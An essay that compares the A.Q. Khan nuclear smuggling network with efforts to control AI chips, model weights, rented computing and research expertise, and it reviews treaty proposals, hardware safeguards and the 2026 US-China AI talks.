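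Libya's lack of tacit knowledge held back its nuclear program more than any export control did. Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages: a new user gets access to it, puts it into production, fits it into existing systems, and then faces other countries' countermeasures. Libya got access to centrifuges but stalled at production. A copied AI model performs like the original as soon as someone loads it onto suitable chips, so a thief can skip most of the production stage. Training a model from scratch still takes skills that few people have.

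Libya was also an unusually good customer to negotiate with. It wanted an end to American sanctions, and Gaddafi could order his officials to hand over equipment and name suppliers. China, the main destination for smuggled chips, is much harder to pressure, and AI matters far more to its economy than centrifuges did to Libya's. A terrorist group is unlikely to want anything that a government would offer.

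Pressure on Pakistan worked late and only partly, since Khan's sales continued after he was removed from the laboratory. The United States has more leverage over today's chip hubs than it had over Pakistan, because many data centres in Malaysia and Singapore need American licences for their chips.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty did little to stop Khan's brokers but was more useful when the network was broken up. Libya had joined the treaty, so its centrifuge programme violated a commitment, and the IAEA had the authority to check Libya's declarations. No comparable treaty forbids governments from building or buying powerful AI models, and no international agency has a mandate to inspect them.

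### Model weights

The electronic bomb design that investigators found on computers in several cities was the closest thing in Khan's trade to model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A line that carries one gigabit a second can copy it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes. Libya's plant, by contrast, needed about a million parts. The five containers from the BBC China held 25,442 of them, so at that density the whole order would have filled almost 200 containers.

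To run the model, a thief needs chips with enough memory to hold it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone take up 13 of them, and in practice the thief would use two ordinary servers with eight chips each. Together the servers draw about 20 kilowatts, which a room in an office building can supply, and satellites would not detect them there.

Training a leading model is much harder to hide. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers, more than 47,000 times as much as the thief's two servers. The centrifuge plant Libya wanted would have needed little more than one megawatt to produce 50,000 SWU a year, even at 200 kilowatt-hours per SWU, several times what a modern plant uses. Belfield expected in 2024 that a single training run might need 5 gigawatts by 2030, the output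 of the largest nuclear power stations.

Governments can therefore find the place where a company trains a dangerous model much more easily than they could have found a Libyan enrichment plant, but they have little hope of finding a single stolen copy of the model. Large-scale use of that copy would be visible, because running a thousand copies at once would take some 16,000 chips and 20 megawatts of power.

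Watching a smuggling network before acting against it is riskier when the goods are AI models. The CIA could let centrifuge parts reach Libya because Libya was slow to assemble them and later gave them up. A security service that let a thief copy a model, in the hope of tracing the buyer, could not take it back. Even if the thief's country returned the file, it could not prove that it had kept no other copy.

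Protection therefore has to come before the theft. One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the building. At 10 megabits a second the terabyte takes more than nine days to copy, and at one megabit a second about three months, which gives guards time to notice. But companies have to want such limits, which slow down legitimate work. Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks company security is still unlikely to hold up against a well-resourced state.

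### Rented computing

Someone who rents chips doesn't have to smuggle them, so there is no shipment to intercept. But the provider keeps the machines, knows which account is paying and can cut the customer off in seconds. Stopping the use of a rented cluster is therefore easier than stopping a ship on the high seas, provided that someone knows who the customer is.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that sellers of computing power check their customers' identity, as banks do, and that chips be listed in a worldwide register. A buyer can easily pass a superficial check. Henk Slebos, one of Khan's suppliers, bought Dutch electronics through a Swiss letterbox company, and opening a cloud account in such a company's name would take little more effort. A provider would have to find out who owned the company and where its money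 came from.

The new American rule on remote access covers only customers from China and other embargoed countries, and only when they use more than roughly 760 H100s, enough to run 47 copies of the trillion-parameter model. The rule may slow a large Chinese developer, but it would not cover a criminal group with a front company in Europe.

### Training methods and experienced staff

A better method for training models may be a few lines of code or an idea that someone can explain in conversation. Testing it often takes little hardware. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity, or about 10²¹ operations in total. Eight H100s running at full speed can do that many operations in about a day and a half. Scher knows of no way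 to find every cluster of this size.

Small experiments do not settle whether a method works, though. Many ideas that do well on a few chips fail in a large training run, and the benefit of some of the most important ones changes with scale. A secret group could therefore collect promising ideas with only a few chips, but it would need a large and visible cluster to find out which ones work. Libya was in a similar position with its drawings, except that a large cluster is easier to rent than a maraging-steel rotor is to make.

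People are a better target for controls than ideas. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people could matter to the development of the most advanced AI, with a possible range from thousands to tens of millions. But David Luan, then head of Amazon's laboratory for general AI, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a leading model. A government could plausibly keep track of 150 people, but monitoring tens of thousands, most of whom change jobs for good reasons, would be oppressive.

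The Khan case suggests that experts could help others evade a ban on AI research. Khan took his knowledge from Amsterdam to Pakistan, and two of his South African suppliers had worked for South Africa's own nuclear programme. A government that shuts down a weapons programme leaves experts with a rare skill and no lawful use for it, and a worldwide ban on AI research would do the same to far more people. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, would have inspectors interview former researchers and track where they work. It cites as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work. Paying experts to do other work is probably more humane than monitoring them, and it gives them less reason to seek out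 a middleman like Tahir.

AI may soon make expert staff less important. Companies are working to automate their own researchers, and Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect. A thief who copied such a system would also get its research expertise, whereas the centrifuges shipped to Libya could not come with the engineers who understood them.

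### Proposals that borrow from nuclear controls

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that the great powers should deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, and should cooperate to keep powerful AI from terrorists. The cooperation has three parts. "Compute security" means knowing where advanced chips are and stopping smugglers, much as governments track fissile material. "Information security" means protecting model weights from theft. "AI security" means building safeguards into models so that they refuse to help with a weapon, as companies that make DNA to order can refuse to make a known pathogen. The first two match the lessons of the Khan case fairly well. The third has no real counterpart there, because nobody can build a centrifuge that is unable to enrich uranium beyond 4 per cent.

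Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement copies the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify that a country regulates its most advanced AI properly, and only certified countries could import the best chips. The plan would start with a unique number for each chip and a register of owners, then add records of every transfer and random audits, and later add security features in the chips themselves. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) makes a similar suggestion. It is named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which the United States promised to spread the benefits of nuclear technology while containing its dangers.

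A register would have made the Super Micro scheme harder, because each missing server would have had a number and an owner responsible for it. But the plan depends on every important chip maker taking part. China has its own manufacturers, and if they sold freely to countries that refused certification, the import ban would be much less effective.

In *Part III* of a study of hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose putting the control inside the machine. A separate "guarantee processor", sealed in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip, would prove what the chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Two rival blocs that did not trust each other's engineers could each supply their own processor, and the device would lock whenever the processors disagreed.

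Inspectors would also have to watch the factories, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that they thoroughly test one in every thousand finished devices. If someone slips *n* tampered devices into production, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 95 per cent for 3,000 devices, 63 per cent for 1,000, and less than 2 per cent for 16, which is enough to run one stolen model. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered computing would probably remain available, and that a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a model. Their system is meant for large data centres, and it would be much better at enforcing a limit on training than at containing a model that had already leaked.

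The main obstacle may be getting companies to adopt such chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says that adoption is a bigger problem than the engineering, and that public money could pay for trials in hospitals, schools and farm advice services. Countries would then have some reason to want the chips besides Washington's support for them.

Research methods are harder to control than chips. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes limits on research as well as chips, because better methods could otherwise cancel out a limit on chips. Scher lists 28 ways to check or support such limits and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work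 the most promising against secret projects.

The officers who pursued Khan would have recognized several items on the list. Scher suggests undercover operations against researchers willing to join a secret project and chip owners willing to rent to one. Fake companies like Lawler's could serve the same purpose by offering unregistered chips for rent and seeing who responded. Another idea is to have inspectors or their software read the code of every large training run. A secret group that had found a new method on its own few chips would then reveal the method when it tried to use a monitored cluster.

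These measures have a drawback that the pursuit of Khan did not. Unlike building centrifuges for a Libyan bomb, AI research is a respectable occupation, and much of it is published. Scher warns that governments could use these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He guesses that a ban would cut work on the most advanced AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

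### No Proliferation Security Initiative for AI

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for an AI version of the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI). The Strategist's *Counterproliferation in the age of AI* (2023) discusses AI and the PSI together, but it focuses on the risk that AI could help people make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It points out that the tools for making a virus are now small enough to order online, so ships taking part in the PSI will seldom encounter them.

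The draft treaty comes closest. As a last resort, members could take "protective actions", including "interdiction or seizure of covered chip clusters", against anyone trying to build superintelligence. A covered cluster is any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The two servers in the example above fall just within the limit, so they would need no monitoring. At full speed they would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most the treaty would allow in a training run.

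In other respects the draft treaty is almost the opposite of the PSI. The PSI's founders promised to stay within existing law and avoided any claim to pre-emptive self-defence. The draft treaty bases its protective actions on that claim, and extends them to cyber-sabotage and military attacks on data centres, even in countries that have not joined. Governments that would not let navies seize missiles from passing ships are unlikely to agree to these terms soon.

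A more modest arrangement could borrow the PSI's working methods. Members would name an office reachable at any hour, review whether their laws let them inspect a suspicious server shipment, and promise to consider requests to freeze a rented cluster or preserve its records. The country hosting the data centre would have the role that the flag state has for ships. It would be a useful arrangement for chips and rented computing, and it would need no new treaty.

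It would have to work faster than the PSI. Some of the American boarding agreements give the flag state two hours to answer. If a thief began copying the terabyte when the request went out, 90 per cent of it would be copied by the deadline. Members would have to let the cloud provider stop the transfer at once and raise any objections afterwards.

The arrangement would also need rules to enforce, and the rules on AI are largely American. In December 2025 the State Department announced Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains with eleven signatories. But its purpose is to compete with China, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, so other countries would find it hard to accept it as a neutral enforcer.

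### Objections to non-proliferation for AI

Many companies lawfully publish their models' weights, which anyone can then download. Scher suggests that the methods known to the open-source community are perhaps several months behind the best. If Urenco had published its centrifuge designs a few months after finishing them, Khan would have had little to steal. Guarding unpublished weights therefore provides a delay about as long as that gap, and only limits on publication could lengthen it.

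A delay of a few months can still be useful. If a new model is good at finding flaws in software, the software's makers can use the time to repair them before criminals have an equally good model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect, and proposes controls in chips instead. Those controls would help with large data centres, but they could not recall a published model that runs on two unregistered servers.

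Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips will not stay a bottleneck, because smugglers evade the controls and developers are learning to build capable models with less computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a very competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals by using memory more efficiently and training on data generated by other models. CNAS (2024) had already noted that the amount of hardware needed for a given dangerous ability shrinks over time, so controls have to cover more and more chips to have the same effect. If the number of chips needed halved every year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 300 in five years.

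Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts lower the limit whenever a model reached the same performance with less computing. This works for a while, but the limit would eventually cover machines that ordinary businesses own. Chatham House instead recommends combining limits on training, checks on cloud customers, and restrictions on what people may ask the most capable models to do. Belfield concedes that his own plans would be much less attractive if better algorithms or scattered training sites made large clusters unnecessary. The objection is therefore strong against any chip control meant to last for decades, but weaker against controls on the most advanced models of the next few years, because developers still need large clusters to find out which ideas work.

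A more immediate problem is that governments have no agreed definition of AI contraband. In the nuclear case, they disagreed about steel balls and inverters, but they all knew that uranium enriched to 90 per cent was for bombs or a few special reactors. AI has no comparable threshold. Belfield described 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny of a training run, while the draft treaty would ban any run above 10²⁴, a hundredth of that. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 20 times as much computing as the draft treaty would allow.

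Even the United States has changed its policy. The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered cloud access and the theft of weights as well as chips, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. Governments could instead define contraband by what a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Most would probably agree that terrorists should not have such a model. But Scher notes that nobody can yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, so a test can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

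Many countries also suspect that the controls serve American business. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a two-track policy in which the United States tightens access to advanced chips while promoting complete packages of American AI technology abroad. According to Chatham House, Washington has also relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips while putting a 25 per cent tariff on them. Taxing the chips makes it hard to persuade other governments that they are too dangerous to sell.

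The nuclear suppliers faced a similar suspicion, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty addressed it in part by promising civilian technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Belfield's agency would also share the benefits of AI as well as inspect it. Sharing the benefits is the best available answer, but it requires the United States to let foreign competitors have good chips once they meet the safety conditions, and its current rules for Malaysia and Singapore conflict with this.

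### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments began negotiating about the risks of AI. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that their countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes him as wanting "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". Days later, when Xi Jinping visited the White House, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

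Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

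The talks are unlikely to produce an agreement on chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that export controls were not part of the September discussions, and the United States tightened its controls again just before the Shenzhen meeting. Those controls are aimed at China, so it has no reason to help enforce them.

An agreement aimed at third parties is more plausible. Neither government wants terrorists to have a model that can design a pathogen, or criminals to hold one stolen from its own companies. China has helped with some interdictions of North Korean cargo without joining the PSI, and it could take the same approach to AI. The two governments could use the incident channel to warn each other that someone had stolen a model, or to ask each other to shut down a rented cluster. Published descriptions of the channel mention neither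 use, but it is new and the governments have said little about what counts as an incident.

Open-weight models will be harder to agree on. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how Beijing is courting other countries with open-source AI, which gives it a reason to resist limits on publication. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. But according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. If both countries tested their models for the same dangerous abilities, they would have the start of a shared list of what nobody should publish or sell.
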